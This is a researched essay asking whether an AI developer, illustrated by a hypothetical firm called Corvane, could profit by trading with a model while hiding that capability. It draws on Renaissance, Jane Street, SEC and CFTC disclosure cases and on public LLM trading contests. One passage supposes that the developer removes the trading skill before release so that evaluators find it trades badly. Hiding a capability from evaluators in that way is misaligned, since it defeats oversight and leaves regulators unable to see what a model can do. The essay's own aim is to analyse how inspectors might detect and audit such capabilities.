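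In that draft, returns fell by about 10% before publication, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and by about 35% after it. The final version, published in 2016, covered 97 predictors and found larger falls, of 26% before publication and 58% after it. McLean and Pontiff attributed the difference of 32 percentage points, about a third of a strategy's original return, to investors who had learned from the research. By this estimate, roughly two-fifths of the original return remains after both publication and the correction for luck.

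Later work casts doubt on how much of the fall is due to publication. Predictors found by searching through data with a computer, with no published paper behind them, keep 51% of their original returns after the sample period, compared with 53% for published predictors. Luck in the original data or a general improvement in market pricing could therefore explain much of the decline in both groups. Luck also seems to explain some forecasts of the whole stock market. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov retested 46 variables that academics had used for such forecasts and found that many no longer worked, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

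The 32-point estimate may therefore be too high for academic predictors, but it could still be too low for a strategy like Medallion's. Anyone could have found the academic predictors in public data, and some funds may have been using them before researchers published them. Publishing Medallion's code would give rivals something they had failed to work out, and because the fund earns so little on each trade, a small loss per trade would ruin it.

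### Holdings that hedge funds hide

US law requires managers of at least $100 million in listed shares and similar securities to publish those holdings on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. A manager can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, for permission to leave some holdings off the public form, usually for up to a year. The request must describe the strategy behind each position and explain how publication would expose it. The procedure is a working example of a confidential channel, because the SEC receives information that is withheld from the public.

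When the confidential period ends, or if the SEC refuses the request, the manager has to publish the missing holdings in an amendment. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) compared these amendments with the original forms for 1999 to 2007. The final sample contained 52,272 ordinary filings by 3,134 institutions and 1,554 confidential filings by 232 institutions. Hedge funds were about 30% of all institutions but made 56% of the confidential filings. Hedge funds that filed confidentially hid about a third of their portfolios by value.

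Over twelve months, the hidden holdings beat hedge funds' disclosed holdings by an annualised 5.2% to 7.5% after adjustment for risk. Managers presumably ask to hide their best ideas, so this does not prove that secrecy produced the extra return. The funds also took almost three times as long to build the hidden positions, and their own continued buying could have pushed prices up.

Refused requests are better evidence that secrecy had value. When a refusal forced a fund to publish within 180 days, the shares it had been hiding rose by about 1% on average. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change when funds published after a similar delay without a refusal. Investors apparently learned something valuable from the forced disclosures, so a fund that was still buying would have had to pay more.

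The SEC refused 17.4% of requests in the initial sample. In August 2007 D. E. Shaw, a large computer-driven hedge fund manager, submitted a blank form and asked to hide its whole portfolio, saying that others were copying its trades. The SEC refused in October, and the firm had to list 3,991 positions worth $79 billion. But refusals usually took between two and twelve months, so even an unsuccessful applicant got a useful delay, which could be as good as approval for a strategy that makes its money within weeks.

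Confidentiality can also mislead other investors. In August 1997, Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, left its well-known 8% stake in the bank Wells Fargo off its public form because it had reported the stake confidentially. The bank's share price fell 5.8% within an hour. Investors had treated the omission as bad news, as the theory of unraveling predicts, but they were mistaken. The SEC tightened its rules the following year.

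Officials would learn little about a strategy like Medallion's from Form 13F in any case, because the form lists shares held on a single day, such as the last day of March, and the fund may hold shares for only seconds. The form does not cover commodity futures, so officials would learn nothing from it about Corvane.

### What the tax authorities could see

Renaissance's longest dispute with the US government was over tax. American investors pay a lower rate on profits from assets they have held for more than a year, but Medallion traded too fast to normally benefit. In 2005 the fund began relying on basket options, contracts whose value followed a particular collection of shares. A bank held the shares and traded them at Renaissance's direction, while Medallion owned only the option. If Medallion kept the option for more than a year, it could report the profit as a long-term gain, even though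 the bank had constantly bought and sold the shares.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a public hearing on its investigation in July 2014, and its *Abuse of Structured Financial Products* (2014) lists the 68 exhibits it released. The subcommittee found that Renaissance had put more than $34 billion through the options and may have avoided more than $6 billion in tax, according to Accounting Today's *Renaissance Avoided More Than $6 Billion Tax, Senators Say*. Peter Brown, then the firm's co-chief executive, replied that the options protected the fund from large losses and let it borrow more. In 2021 the firm's current and former executives agreed to pay as much as $7 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties, Fox Business reports. People who had been on its board during the disputed years, and their spouses, had to treat all the gains they had claimed as long-term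 from the options as short-term. Other investors did so for 80% of those gains and paid no penalties.

Investigators could settle the tax question without learning how Medallion chose its trades. They needed the option contracts and evidence of who controlled the shares, how often the shares were traded and how much they earned. The subcommittee gave this kind of material to an outside tax specialist, Steve Rosenthal, who used it to judge whether the gains were really long-term. The disclosure does not seem to have damaged the fund, which returned 25% in 2016, two years after the hearing. A regulator could similarly ask Corvane how much its models earn and in which markets, without asking how they do it.

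The case also shows how slow such inquiries can be, since sixteen years passed between Medallion's first heavy use of the options and the settlement. Rosenthal told Fox Business that the tax authority often lacks the resources to pursue complicated cases. But the authority had an advantage that an AI regulator may not have. Medallion's investors had to report their profits every year, so the authority only had to dispute how they were labeled.

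### What an AI developer could copy

Corvane could adopt much of Medallion's arrangement. It could trade its own money up to the strategy's capacity, bind the few researchers involved to secrecy, and pay them partly in trading profits.

The rest of Corvane's business would make secrecy harder. Medallion has no product to advertise, whereas Corvane needs customers for its assistant, investors to pay for computing and recruits who have plenty of other offers. A successful trading record would impress investors and recruits more than almost any benchmark score. Corvane could show it to them privately, but anyone who saw it could leak it.

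The financial press was reporting the after-fee returns of Renaissance's Medallion fund by about 2000. The fund kept making money because knowing that it had an edge did not tell anyone how to copy it. This is a reason to doubt that Corvane would lose its profits simply by admitting that its model can trade. But Corvane has less protection than Renaissance had, because AI developers train similar models on similar data. News that one model trades well might be enough to prompt a rival to try its own.

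Corvane's assistant creates a problem that Renaissance never faced, because Renaissance did not sell its trading system to the public. If the assistant shares the trading model's skill, some customers will discover it, and those who trade on it will compete with Corvane for the same mispricing. Corvane would then have a reason to remove that skill before selling the assistant, and an evaluator who tested the assistant would correctly find that it trades badly.

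## Jane Street's options trades in India

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, revealed part of a trading secret when it went to court to protect it. India's market regulator began examining the firm's trades the same month, and in July 2025 it accused Jane Street of manipulating share prices to profit from options. Jane Street denies this, and no court or tribunal has decided whether it is true.

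### The lawsuit

In February 2024 two Jane Street traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, resigned to join Millennium, the hedge fund group that had paid Renaissance $20 million in 2007. Jane Street sued both men and Millennium in April, alleging that the traders had taken a secret strategy with them. Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024) describes research that began in 2018, included costly trades to test the idea, and grew from five people to about twenty-five. The firm blacked out the passages that would have identified the strategy. It had protected the strategy with confidentiality agreements, encryption and restricted access, but it does not usually stop staff from joining competitors.

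Jane Street could censor its own filings but could not control what its opponents said aloud, and part of the secret came out at a hearing on 19 April. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), the hearing inadvertently revealed that the strategy involved options trading in India and had made the firm a $1 billion profit in 2023. Chakraborty, Mookerjee and Vishnoi (2024), in *Jane Street’s $1 Billion Trade Puts Spotlight on Indian Options*, reported that Millennium's lawyers let the country slip.

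Jane Street also could not play down its profits. An intellectual property lawyer told Claims Journal (2024) that a company claiming a trade secret must show that the secret has economic value because others do not know it. Jane Street therefore had to persuade a court that its method was valuable and unknown, and doing so made the method more interesting to others.

The judge, Paul Engelmayer, refused to stop the defendants from using the strategy, BNN Bloomberg reported. He doubted at first that Jane Street had identified a real trade secret, and ordered it to describe the strategy to its former traders in more detail. The two traders said they had relied on experience and expertise and had used no secret algorithms.

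Jane Street said its profits had fallen by 50% and blamed a new competitor. That drop is close to the 56% loss in the example of two firms and one mispricing. But the defendants said Jane Street's India options team had posted record results in the months after the traders left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). Both claims could be true if one strategy lost profits while the rest of the team did well, but the record results make it harder to believe that the departures did lasting damage.

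The parties settled in December 2024 without disclosing the terms. The evidence they had exchanged to prepare for trial included a text message in which Schadewald mocked Millennium's "dumb strategies".

### How an index option could reward a push

A stock index is an average of share prices. Bank Nifty, the index at the centre of the Indian case, follows 12 banks and gives larger banks more weight. Index options let people bet on the index without buying the shares. A put option pays if the index closes below a set level, called the strike, and a call option pays if the index closes above it.

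Suppose an index is at 1,000 on the morning its options expire. A put with a strike of 1,010 pays one dollar for every point the index closes below 1,010. It costs about $11, because it will pay $10 if the index doesn't move and could pay much more. A firm now buys $7 million of the shares in the index, which lifts the index to 1,010. The put would now pay nothing unless the index fell, so its price drops to about $4. The firm then buys 100,000 of these puts for $400,000.

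In the afternoon the firm sells its shares, and the index falls back to 1,000. The puts pay $1 million, for a profit of $600,000. The firm loses perhaps $35,000 on the shares, because its own orders pushed the price up as it bought and down as it sold. It still makes $565,000, mostly from the people who sold it the puts and had priced them using an index that the firm had temporarily raised.

This works only if the share market is small enough for trades to move its prices and the options market is large enough to absorb a much bigger bet. On 17 January 2024, trading in Bank Nifty options, converted into an equivalent amount of shares, was worth 353 times the trading in the banks' shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options that day, while fewer than 5,000 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks.

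### What the regulator alleged

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) set out its case against Jane Street in a 105-page interim order on 3 July 2025, attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The order's main example is 17 January 2024, Jane Street's most profitable day in Bank Nifty options. HDFC Bank had announced disappointing results the evening before, and the index opened 3% down.

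SEBI alleged that between 9:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth about $515 million at the July 2025 exchange rate. Over the same period, the firm bought puts and sold calls, a bet against the index equivalent to selling $3.8 billion of shares, 7.3 times what it had bought. It then sold almost all the shares and futures by the close. It lost about $7 million on them and made $87 million on the options.

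In the first eight minutes of trading, Jane Street bought about $67 million of the six largest banks' shares and futures while the index rose by roughly 600 points. It also built an options position worth about $1 billion in the opposite direction. SEBI argued that the share trades made no economic sense except as a way to move the index.

SEBI also alleged a simpler pattern, in which Jane Street traded heavily near the close to move the price at which its options would settle. On 10 July 2024, the firm sold about $330 million of bank shares and futures in the last hour of trading while holding a bet of about $5 billion against the index.

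To choose which days to examine, SEBI ranked the days from January 2023 to March 2025 by Jane Street's profit in Bank Nifty options. It took the top 30, kept the 19 on which options expired, and narrowed those to 17 after looking at the trades minute by minute. It added one day from its preliminary review, then found the two-step pattern on 15 of the 18 days and the closing pattern on the other three. It later added three days in May 2025 on which it saw the closing pattern in another index, Nifty. By then the exchange, on SEBI's instructions, had warned the firm to stop such trading.

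### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street denied manipulation before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It says its trades were ordinary arbitrage, meaning buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive.

Suppose the shares in an index cost 1,000, but its options are priced as though the index were at 1,010. A trader buys the shares, buys a put with a strike of 1,010 and sells a call with the same strike for the same price as the put. If the index closes at 900, the shares lose 100 and the put pays 110. If it closes at 1,100, the shares gain 100 and the call costs the trader 90. Either way, the trader makes 10. If the prices converge earlier in the day, the trader can sell the shares and close the options then. An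 observer would see someone buy shares while betting against the index and then sell the shares, which is the order of events SEBI described. This kind of arbitrage is legal and keeps prices in the two markets consistent.

In August 2024 Jane Street told SEBI that its trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta" or "manage overall delta". Delta measures how much a position gains or loses when the index moves. A firm that has sold many calls to customers loses money if the index rises, so it can buy shares to offset part of that risk and sell them when it no longer needs the hedge. SEBI dismissed this explanation as bland.

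Some of SEBI's evidence is also weaker than it looks. SEBI added up the price changes at each of Jane Street's share trades and concluded that the firm had pushed the index up by 49,048 points that morning. The index stood at only about 47,000, so this cannot be the firm's real effect. SEBI then calculated everyone else's effect by subtraction, as a fall of 49,194 points, but two figures calculated this way must nearly cancel whenever the index moves little. The measure does show that Jane Street was willing to pay more than the last price to buy quickly, as an arbitrageur in a hurry might be. SEBI also chose the firm's most profitable days, which guaranteed a sample in which its bets had made money, although SEBI said that it relied on the trading patterns and not on the profits.

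The difference in size is harder for Jane Street to explain. In simple arbitrage the two sides are about equal, and $515 million of shares cannot balance a $3.8 billion bet in options. SEBI accepts that betting on a fall is legitimate, but a firm that expects shares to fall does not normally buy them so aggressively. To defend itself convincingly, Jane Street would have to explain why it needed those shares that morning and why it sold them when it did.

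### The money and the appeal

SEBI issued the order before hearing Jane Street's reply. It barred four of the firm's companies from trading and impounded 48.4 billion rupees, which Fortune (2025) put at $570 million. The ban would end once the firm paid that sum into an escrow account, from which it could withdraw money only with SEBI's permission. After that, the firm would still have to avoid the alleged patterns, and exchanges would monitor its trading. Jane Street paid, and SEBI lifted the ban. The firm gets the money back if the investigation clears it.

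The impounded sum is SEBI's calculation of the firm's options profit on the 21 days. SEBI did not subtract the losses on shares and futures or try to estimate what Jane Street would have earned without moving the index. The firm made $4.3 billion in India between January 2023 and March 2025, about seven and a half times the impounded sum. SEBI had made no specific allegation about most of these profits. It had looked closely only at some of the most profitable days and said many more might deserve investigation.

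By late 2026 the two sides were still arguing over documents. In September Jane Street told the tribunal that investigations by SEBI and the exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). SEBI's chronology lists a November 2024 report from the exchange but not its conclusion. Jane Street wanted detailed order logs, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI called the amount of data requested "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026), and said the identities were irrelevant because it had not alleged collusion.

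The tribunal finished hearing the dispute on 21 October and reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI said its investigation was still under way. The tribunal's decision will settle what Jane Street can see, but not whether it manipulated the market.

### What alerted the regulator

According to SEBI's order, the inquiry started in April 2024, when SEBI read two press reports about the lawsuit, one of which said that a hearing had revealed the strategy's connection to India. SEBI began a preliminary examination of Jane Street's trades, asked the exchange to investigate in July, and received the firm's explanation in August.

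In December, SEBI's own monitoring showed unusual volatility on days when options expired, with a few traders taking by far the largest risks. SEBI then set up a team to investigate further. The team might have found Jane Street without the lawsuit, but the lawsuit had given SEBI a lead eight months earlier. The trades of 17 January were already three months old when Millennium's lawyers mentioned India, so the records alone had not been enough to start an inquiry.

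The public record does not show whether the strategy in the lawsuit was the trading that SEBI later challenged. But the case shows that a firm can draw a regulator's attention to a profitable business by suing to protect it, even without revealing its method. Here that depended on a dispute with departing staff and a slip in court, so such lawsuits would not be a reliable way to find other secrets. Corvane could avoid this exposure by keeping its researchers happy, or by letting them leave without suing.

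Once SEBI was interested, it could look back more than a year because the exchange had recorded the time, price, quantity and account for every trade. SEBI linked Jane Street's companies partly through the email domain they had used to open accounts. Like the officials who examined Renaissance's taxes, SEBI did not need to know how the firm chose its trades. An AI evaluator has no comparable record of what a developer's models do. An exchange would record Corvane's futures trades but not that a model had chosen them. An evaluator who read about the model in a newspaper would have to ask Corvane for its internal logs.

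## The American attempt to inspect trading firms' source code

India's market regulator could see every trade Jane Street made, but it had to infer the firm's reasons. When a computer chooses the trades, those reasons may be in its source code, the instructions programmers write for it. Between 2015 and 2020 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees the futures markets, tried to get easier access to trading firms' code and then gave up.

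### What each version demanded

The CFTC could already obtain source code with a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, if its commissioners voted for one. The firm could challenge the subpoena, as Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) points out.

In November 2015 the CFTC's commissioners unanimously proposed a broad set of rules for automated trading. *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) reports that automated systems had taken part in more than 60% of futures trading over nearly two years. The commission wanted to prevent accidents like the one in 2012 at Knight Capital, a share-trading firm that lost more than $460 million through a coding error. The rules would have required firms to test their trading programs and limit the size and frequency of their orders.

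Each firm would also have had to keep a repository of all the code it used in live trading, with a record of who changed it, when and why. The CFTC put this repository under its general record-keeping rule, so officials could have inspected it without a subpoena or a vote. According to LexBlog, that rule makes records "open to inspection by any representative" of the CFTC or the Justice Department, and firms must produce them promptly.

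Many firms and trade associations objected, and in November 2016 the commissioners voted two to one to approve a revised proposal. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) said that the commission had never intended to collect code routinely. The new version required firms to keep their code for five years, along with any records of changes and any logs of their trading systems' activity. Officials could see these records only if the commissioners voted for a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for information that the CFTC's surveillance staff can normally issue on their own authority. A subpoena would typically be used to investigate suspected lawbreaking, while a special call would let officials study events such as a sudden price collapse without accusing anyone.

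The revised rules covered only firms that averaged at least 20,000 trades a day over six months. The CFTC estimated that about 120 firms met that threshold. Corvane's $50 million account would probably have made too few trades to be covered.

In June 2020 the commission voted three to two to withdraw both versions of the proposal. In its notice in the Federal Register (2020), it ruled out compelling firms to hand over source code without a subpoena. The withdrawal also ended the plan to make firms preserve their code, although two trade associations for hedge funds had supported such a requirement.

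The replacement, called the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, does not mention source code and puts no duties directly on trading firms. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and deal with disruptions from electronic trading, check all electronic orders before accepting them, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) says the proposal drew on extensive discussions with members of FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* says exchanges might not need any new controls to comply. Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against the principles, criticized them for the same reason.

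### What officials could learn from code

Supporters of access wanted officials to be able to work out what caused a market disruption. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the CFTC that without code officials faced "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". "Impossible" is too strong, since the Securities and Exchange Commission identified the failures at Knight Capital with its existing powers. But trading records show only what a program did, and many programs could have made the same trades. With the code, investigators can also find out what the program would have done in other circumstances. In the Jane Street case, it would have helped to know whether the firm would have bought the bank shares that morning if it had not also been betting against the index.

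Others doubted that officials could use the code. "I don't know what they would do with it," said Representative Michael Conaway, who chaired a congressional hearing on the proposal (FIA, 2016). Several firms told the CFTC that its staff would not understand the code, or that code alone would not explain a strange trade. The second objection is stronger, because a program's behaviour also depends on its settings and the market data it receives. At a CFTC meeting in 2016, the trading firm KCG said that if one of its own programs went wrong, it would start with the log files and might then ask a developer to explain the code. The CFTC responded by adding logs to the records firms had to keep.

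Giancarlo, a commissioner who opposed the access provisions, also questioned whether the problem was serious enough to justify them. In his *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2015), he noted that the CFTC had cited only three disruptive events in the United States in five and a half years, two of them in share markets it did not regulate. This is a good argument against frequent inspections, but a weaker one against making firms keep their code, because a subpoena cannot recover the version that caused a disruption if the firm has already overwritten it.

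### What firms feared

Firms worried most that someone would steal the code from the government. *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice* (2016) lists recent government security failures. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from one federal agency. A former employee of a banking regulator had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and could not find the drives when the regulator asked for them back. A few hours after the CFTC announced the revised proposal, an attack crashed the agency's servers.

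These incidents show that the risk was real, but requiring a subpoena would have done little to reduce it, because stolen code is equally useful to a rival however the government obtained it. Controlling where officials read the code would have been more effective. Giancarlo suggested that they read it only on the firm's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and return it afterwards. The revised proposal allowed the first two precautions but did not require them. Since both sides found them acceptable, the commission could have written them into the rule.

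An official could also read a firm's code and later take a job with a rival. Federal law forbids current and former officials from disclosing trade secrets, with penalties that include prison, and the CFTC briefs departing staff on their duties. But a former official could use a good idea without disclosing where it came from. Renaissance and Jane Street both ended up in court over departing employees who had signed confidentiality agreements. An official who spent a few days with the code would know less than someone who had helped write it, though.

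Giancarlo's main objection was about due process. A firm can contest a subpoena's scope and timing, or argue that some material is legally privileged, but he said a special call would give it no such opportunity. He also pointed out that a special call would be no faster, because both procedures required a vote. He worried that surveillance staff could pass the code to enforcement staff, who would then not need a subpoena.

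Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman in 2016, replied that officials had long reviewed confidential records of trading strategies, and argued that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines". An article on the Cato Institute's website that attacked the proposal on constitutional grounds conceded that federal regulators had long examined firms' books and records without a warrant or subpoena. Giancarlo thought code was different because it reveals what a firm will do next, whereas ordinary records reveal what it has already bought and sold. That is a good reason to protect code more carefully, and the CFTC could have protected it from needlessly broad demands by including a right to object in the special call. Commissioner Brian Quintenz later called the planned access "likely unconstitutional", but no court decided the question.

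The revised proposal would have been impractical for some trading firms that rented their software. They would have been responsible for producing the supplier's code on request, but some suppliers did not let customers see it. A hedge fund that traded with a rented AI model would be in the same position.

### Europe's written descriptions

The European Union gets information about trading programs mostly without reading their code. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to notify the authority in their home country and the authority responsible for any exchange on which they trade directly, according to FIA's *MiFID II*. Even if it does not suspect wrongdoing, the home authority can then ask for a description of a firm's strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and details of its testing. The article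 does not mention source code, although it lets the authority ask for further information at any time.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard, requires firms to test their programs before using them, to check that the programs follow the exchange's rules and will not contribute to disorderly trading. Firms must also carry out a yearly self-assessment, in which they review their trading systems, algorithms, strategies, governance and emergency plans, and write a validation report. They must also test whether their systems can withstand heavier order flow. The Dutch regulator, AFM, provides a form on which firms grade themselves on each article of the standard as "good", "pass", "insufficient" or "not applicable".

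A firm could truthfully give itself the top grade throughout without mentioning how much money its programs made, because the standard is meant to keep markets orderly and a very profitable program can be orderly. The initial notification would be more useful to someone looking for a hidden capability. If the law treated a European Corvane as an investment firm, two financial authorities would know that it traded by algorithm. An AI evaluator who learned this from them would have a reason to ask about the trading model.

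There is little public evidence of how often American or European authorities ask firms for more information. Massad said that the CFTC had obtained source code and kept it confidential, but he did not say how many times. Britain kept the European standard after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority reviewed several firms that trade with their own money. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports that the regulator found improved self-assessments, but also outdated policies, poor documentation and uneven oversight by compliance staff. These findings suggest that officials learn something from self-assessments, mainly about how carefully firms manage their programs.

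### Four levels of access

An inspector can ask a firm for its method, a description of the method, test results, or a record of the method's effects. Each of these reveals something different to the inspector, and to a rival if it leaks.

| Level of access | Example | What the inspector can learn | What a rival could gain from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | Orders, profits and price movements | What the system has already done | Proof that the system makes money, and perhaps clues to how |
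| Test results | A stress test | How the system behaves under the test's conditions | A measure of how good the system is, if the test covers profit |
| Description | A summary of the strategy and its limits | What the system does, by the firm's own account | An idea to try |
| Method | Source code, settings and logs | What the system would do in other conditions | The means to copy the system |

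A firm usually loses more from disclosures further down the table, but the order can change depending on the secret. A rival would learn almost nothing from a stress test on one of Renaissance's programs. But a test showing that Corvane's model makes money on futures could attract imitators, and a vague description, such as "the model trades commodity futures", would reveal less than that test.

At the last level, an AI developer also risks more than a conventional trading firm, and an inspector learns less from reading the code. Corvane's source code might be a few thousand ordinary lines that pass market data to a neural network and send the resulting orders to an exchange. The skill is in the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. A thief who copied the weights and the code could start trading with them, but an inspector could not work out the strategy by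 reading the numbers.

The inspector would learn more by running the model on Corvane's own computers with market data the inspector chooses. This would show what the model does in conditions it has not yet encountered, which was the main advantage of having the code. The weights would never leave the building, but Corvane would still have to trust the inspector with the results.

The inspector could also start with the effects of a firm's trading and ask for more only if they were hard to explain, as KCG would check its logs before turning to the code. Most firms would then never have to show anyone their methods. But this works only if the firm still has the version of the model that made the trades, so the inspector would need a rule that makes firms keep everything.

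## Whether AI developers could profit by trading in secret

The Corvane example assumes that the company's model trades well. Several commentators have argued that a real developer with a superior model would also trade with it before selling it. In public tests, language models trading by themselves have mostly lost money. But these tests are weak evidence of what a developer could do with its best model, good market data and a team of experienced traders.

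### The case for trading first

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, argued on social media in March 2026 that the first lab to build a superhuman AI would almost certainly "keep it quiet for as long as they could". He reasoned that financial markets would be the easiest way to make money fast from such an AI, "almost by definition". He thought trading would be better than charging for API access, which lets customers' software use a model. gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026) quotes his post.

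A market price already combines the forecasts of many professionals and their computers. To profit from trading, a developer's model has to beat all of them together by more than the cost of trading. Current models are about as good as skilled people at some kinds of forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Even after this improvement, a trader who is only as good as other professionals usually cannot profit from a price that those professionals have helped to set.

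*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even without superhuman AI, AI companies may keep their best models to themselves and use them in a few very profitable industries. It predicts that investors will stop funding the companies' losses after about one more round of capital. The companies cannot cut research without falling behind, and they cannot raise prices much because openly available models catch up within 6 to 12 months. The essay's main example of a profitable industry is trading, particularly strategies that already use language models to interpret news and earnings reports. Many employees of AI companies used to work at trading firms.

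A developer that trades for itself does not have to share the profit with a customer, and it keeps its edge from competitors. According to the essay, the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. By that rule, a second firm would halve the total and leave the first with a quarter of its earlier profit. The rule overstates the loss in the earlier example of a mispriced share, where a second firm reduced the total by 11% and the first firm's profit by 56%. But a 56% loss is still a good reason not to sell the method.

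According to the essay, developers are showing early signs of this change by keeping models in house for longer and working with trading firms. Neither practice is good evidence of secret trading. Developers use internal models to build the next generation, as the essay acknowledges, and a developer that sells its model to trading firms gives up the exclusive use it should want if the argument is right.

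Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, considers a different use for an unreleased model. A developer far ahead of its rivals can sell access at a high price. Developers that are level with each other should compete on products built with their models. A developer with a narrow lead might do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build products nobody else can make. This would not hide the model's abilities for long, because the developer would have to advertise the products.

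### What trading could add to a developer's income

According to the forum essay, the trading industry earns about $200 billion a year in net trading revenue, and some firms earn as much as $50 billion. Net trading revenue is roughly what a firm gains from its trades after direct costs such as exchange fees. The essay gives no source for either figure. Jane Street earned about $20.5 billion in 2024 and passed that total in the first nine months of 2025, so $50 billion is conceivable for one firm in an exceptional year. The industry total is harder to check because it depends on whether one counts large banks' trading desks as well as specialist firms.

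OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. If the essay's total is right, OpenAI would need a quarter of the whole industry's revenue to earn as much by trading. Renaissance's Medallion fund makes about $3 billion in an average year, which is roughly what OpenAI takes in every three weeks.

However, revenue makes the AI business look better than it is. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported, whereas most of a trading firm's revenue can be profit. Even so, a year of Medallion's profits would cover less than one month of losses at that rate. For one of the largest developers, a trading edge as good as Medallion's would provide useful extra income but would not replace customers. It would matter far more to a small developer with few customers, which could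 pay for several years of research with $3 billion.

Developers could also trade ahead of their own announcements, but this would require only advance knowledge, not a model that trades well.

### Reasons to keep selling

The most obvious cost of withholding the best models is lost sales. Big Technology concedes that doing so would probably destroy a developer's API revenue, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were heading towards stock-market listings. A listing would also make secrecy harder, because listed companies publish audited accounts, and investors would ask about any trading profit large enough to affect those accounts. These objections are weaker if the developer trades quietly while still selling a slightly worse model.

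Close rivals reduce the value of a secret. In the earlier example, Corvane chose between $2 billion a year from trading and $200 million a year from customers who wanted trading advice. If its lead lasted 6 to 12 months, as the forum essay estimates, the secret would be worth between $0.95 billion and $1.8 billion, compared with $1 billion for the extra subscriptions. The actual lead may be shorter. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best freely downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. With a lead that short, Corvane would earn about twice as much by selling the advice. But an unreleased model may be months ahead of anything on the market, and a rival with an equally capable model still has to turn it into a trading system.

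Another obstacle is that only so much money can be traded profitably on any one mispricing, and a cleverer model cannot raise that limit. But it could find more mispricings, and a developer whose model found hundreds of unrelated ones could trade far more money than the Medallion fund does.

Trading also requires things that a language model cannot supply. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Amadeo Alentorn, who runs computer-driven share funds at Jupiter Asset Management, lists data, infrastructure and enough assets to operate at scale. Jupiter has collected data live for 20 years, so it knows what information was available on any past day. It also uses private records of its own trading costs to estimate what tomorrow's trades will cost. When a model correctly predicts that a share will rise by 0.10%, the firm makes money if trading costs 0.06%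 but loses money if it costs 0.12%.

Alentorn has a commercial reason to say his business is hard to enter, but his point about trading costs is sound. A rich developer can buy most market data and hire traders, but it can build its own trading records only by trading. Partnering with an established firm would be quicker, but more people would then know the secret.

Developers have also said that they do not want to hoard money-making capabilities. Big Technology reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in a July 2026 interview. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power through AI terrifying. The statement makes it more embarrassing for OpenAI to change its policy openly. It is less informative about secret trading, because outsiders cannot check it by looking at what the company sells. A company can trade with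 a model for six months and then release it, or release it without the training that makes it a good trader.

### Language models that trade in public

Since late 2025, several organisations have let language models trade in public without human help. One of the best-known contests is Alpha Arena, run by the American company Nof1. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) explains that each model gets real money and anyone can follow its gains and losses. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a similar test with larger balances, set up by researchers at the University of Hong Kong.

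| Test | Models | Starting balance per model | Length | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies, to November 2025 | 6 | $10,000 | Just over two weeks | Two made money; returns from +22% to −59% |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares, four contests | 8 | $10,000 in each contest | Two weeks | 6 of 32 results were profitable; about a third of all the money was lost |
| University of Hong Kong, mainly currencies, from April 2026 | 10 | $100,000 | Six weeks | Returns from +9.9% to −15.1% |

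In the first contest, the six models turned $60,000 into about $42,300, according to the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won, DeepSeek's model made a small profit, and GPT-5 came last. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost 63%, slightly more than ForkLog's balances show, and was among the models most likely to bet on falling prices.

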